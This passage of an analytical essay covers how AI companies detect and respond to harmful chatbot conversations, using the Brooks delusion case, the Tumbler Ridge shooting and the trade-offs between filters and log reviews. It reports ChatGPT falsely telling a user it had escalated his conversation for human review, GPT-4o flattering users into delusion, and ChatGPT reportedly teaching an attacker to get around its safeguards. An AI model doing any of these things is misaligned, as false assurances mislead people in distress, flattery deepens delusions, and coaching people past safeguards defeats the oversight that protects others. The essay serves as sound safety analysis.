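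*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

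Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had capable classifiers but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Landymore notes that OpenAI had not said whether it used the classifiers. None of these accounts shows that anyone at OpenAI read Brooks's conversation while it was happening.

OpenAI did have more general warnings. In March, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody ever had. Altman asked some of his staff to look into it.

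When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that somebody had to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". A few hours later it said it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was "marked for human review". All of this was false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review and can't see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

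A false assurance like this can lengthen the delay, because a user who believes it may stop looking for help elsewhere. It is also one of the easier failures to find in a log, because a company that knows its chatbot has no way to report anything can treat every such claim as false.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he asked for immediate escalation to the safety or legal team, he received general advice about hallucinations and the thumbs-down button. No detector was needed because Brooks had offered the evidence himself, but his report still didn't reach anyone who could act on it. OpenAI later told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds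 to people in distress.

### Too many conversations for a small team

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

OpenAI's own estimates make such a backlog easy to believe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate that the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania amount to 560,000 people a week. If a reviewer can read 150 short conversations a day, five days a week, OpenAI would need about 750 reviewers to read one conversation from each of those people, not counting false alarms. Long conversations, which may matter most, would take far more time.

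A company can shorten the delay by letting software act without human review. OpenAI now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and parents can receive an alert if their child indicates a plan to harm themselves. However, a mistaken alert reaches the family before a reviewer can correct it.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI's safety systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account months before, and the company banned the account but did not tell the police. The account was therefore detected in time, and the important step was OpenAI's decision about how to respond.

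British Columbia sued OpenAI in September (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The suit also names Altman (The Yeshiva World, *OPENAI SUED*). The province alleges that OpenAI should have alerted the police. It also alleges that Altman apologised publicly but the company never delivered the safety reforms it had promised (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*).

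An American journalist has since published some of the conversations. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* that they show ChatGPT taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. If so, the log contained a failure by the model as well as a threat from the user, and banning the account would not have fixed the model.

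It is harder to establish what OpenAI's reviewers knew when they made their decision. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents about the case, and OpenAI was challenging the order in October, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

**When to call the police.** OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company may revoke access when it detects an attempt to use its tools to "potentially plan or carry out violence". But it contacts the police only about imminent threats, so it will tend not to report a credible threat of an attack that is still months away.

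The case for reporting users to the police more often is that a ban does little to stop an attack. A banned user can open another account or use another company's chatbot, and the company that issued the ban no longer sees what the person is planning. The police can also check facts that a reviewer can't, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened anybody before.

The first argument against reporting users to the police is the number of innocent people who could be reported. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack. The company's detectors and reviewers identify 90 of them but also wrongly report one in 100,000 of the other users, or about 1,000 people. Only about 8% of the reports would then concern a real plan. The rest would lead police to investigate novelists and people who had made dark jokes or been briefly angry.

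A visit from the police can be dangerous. Nolan describes the death of Alex Taylor, who had several psychiatric diagnoses and came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside its software. On 25 April 2025 Taylor told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood" and meant to provoke the police into shooting him. His father called the police that day after an altercation, hoping for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead. OpenAI was not involved in the call, but a report from the company might have led to the same outcome. A nightly scan would have run too late to help, because Taylor died the same day he sent the messages.

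Techdirt argues that demands to hold OpenAI liable for a teenager's suicide led the company to announce that it would spy on users' conversations and report them to law enforcement. Even users who are never reported may stop describing violent or suicidal thoughts to a chatbot because they fear a police visit, and the chatbot then can't steer them towards help.

These arguments apply most strongly to vague threats. They are much weaker when a trained reviewer has read the whole conversation and found a named target, a date and access to a weapon, because few innocent conversations contain all three. A company could report such cases even when the attack is not imminent. It could also publish how many reports it makes so that outsiders can judge whether its threshold is reasonable.

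### What a company can still do afterwards

If the kitchenware shop discovers that its assistant gave 400 customers the wrong returns period, it can email them the correct period and say what it will do for anyone who relied on the mistake. Staff should confirm the error in each conversation before emailing the customer. If only one flag in five were right and the shop sent corrections automatically, it would tell four out of five recipients that a correct answer was wrong.

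Some companies can't contact the people affected. For example, the operator of a free chatbot without accounts has no addresses for its users. An automatic notice may also be the wrong remedy for somebody in Brooks's position, who may not believe it and needs a person to talk to.

The shop also has to add a correction to its log, and it should keep the original answer beside it because investigators need to know what the customer read. If the assistant can look up earlier conversations, the lookup must also return the correction, or the assistant may repeat the 24-month claim when the customer returns. The shop should also keep the false answer out of any data it uses to train a model.

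Developers can repair a model quickly but incompletely. On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, three days after releasing it. Staff traced the flattery to training that gave too much weight to conversations users had liked.

But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also too flattering, partly to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. That version was the default in May, when Brooks had his conversation. OpenAI did not release GPT-5, a less flattering default model, until August, about five months after the first strange emails. A company that withdraws a faulty model should therefore also test the replacement with the tests that exposed the fault.

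The shop can turn a wrong answer about the returns period into a test with one question and one right answer, but a case like Brooks's is harder to test. As in Deployment Simulation, OpenAI could have each new model continue the transcript from several points. That would test whether the model can bring somebody back from a delusion, but not whether it would have encouraged the delusion, because the old model's flattery is already in the transcript. To test that, OpenAI would need another model to play the user from the beginning.

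### Blocking the answer instead

A filter can prevent irreversible harm, but when it wrongly blocks a good answer, the user loses that answer immediately. At 50,000 answers a day, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of good answers would block about 500 of them a day. A false alarm in a log search takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is harmful, *C* the cost of withholding a good answer, and *H* the harm that would remain even if the company corrected a bad answer later. Blocking is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or:

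*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

The shop might set *C* at 1 and estimate *H* as follows:

| Possible fault | *H* | Block if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong returns period | 0.1 | 91% |
| Promise of a refund today | 1 | 50% |
| Dangerous mixture of cleaning products | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The shop should block answers that might cause a cleaning accident, even on slight suspicion, and leave most answers that give a doubtful returns period for the log search, where a slower and more careful judge can check them.

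Delay is less of a problem when a filter only has to recognise known material, because matching an image against a list takes little time and doesn't require understanding the conversation. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time, along with blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation for detecting child sexual abuse material.

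Emotional dependence is harder to judge in a few seconds. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested a language model that checks an ongoing conversation for signs that the user is forming a one-sided relationship with the chatbot. The model makes five separate evaluations, and the researchers compared stricter and looser rules for combining them. The model sometimes detected the problem from the user's first message. But the test used only 30 conversations, all written by Claude, so it is weak evidence about real users.

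The choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose each evaluation catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, and the mistakes are independent:

| Evaluations needed to intervene | Harmful conversations caught | Good conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |
| At least three | 94% | 0.9% |
| Any one | Nearly 100% | 41% |

Shared mistakes would make the real results worse than those in the middle row. The checks also use computing power on every conversation, whereas a log search can run them on just a sample.

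OpenAI has tried to give ChatGPT more of the context that a later reviewer would have, using short safety summaries of earlier chats that ChatGPT can consider when it answers. OpenAI reports that with these summaries, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Without the starting rates, readers can't tell how many unsafe answers remain. A 52% improvement could take the share of safe answers from 30% to 46%, or from 60% to 91%.

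The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could make ChatGPT treat a harmless user as dangerous, or miss a real danger, in every later conversation that uses the summary.

Changing the answer is often better than blocking it. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. The user gets help without waiting for a reviewer, and a false alarm does little more than give someone a phone number they don't need.

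A crisis line or a filter might not have helped Brooks. The danger came from thousands of compliments from ChatGPT, and a single one would seldom justify blocking an answer. Nina Vasan, who directs a laboratory at Stanford, helped compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 much better at detecting mental health problems. But she told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it still couldn't detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

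Stanford (2026) quotes Moore, a researcher who, with colleagues, recommends filters that warn of potentially harmful use. They concede that privacy concerns could prevent this. For harms that develop slowly, the filter could use the previous night's log search. If the search found that most of ChatGPT's recent messages to a user had endorsed an implausible belief, the user's next conversation could start with a more sceptical model while a reviewer read the earlier conversation.
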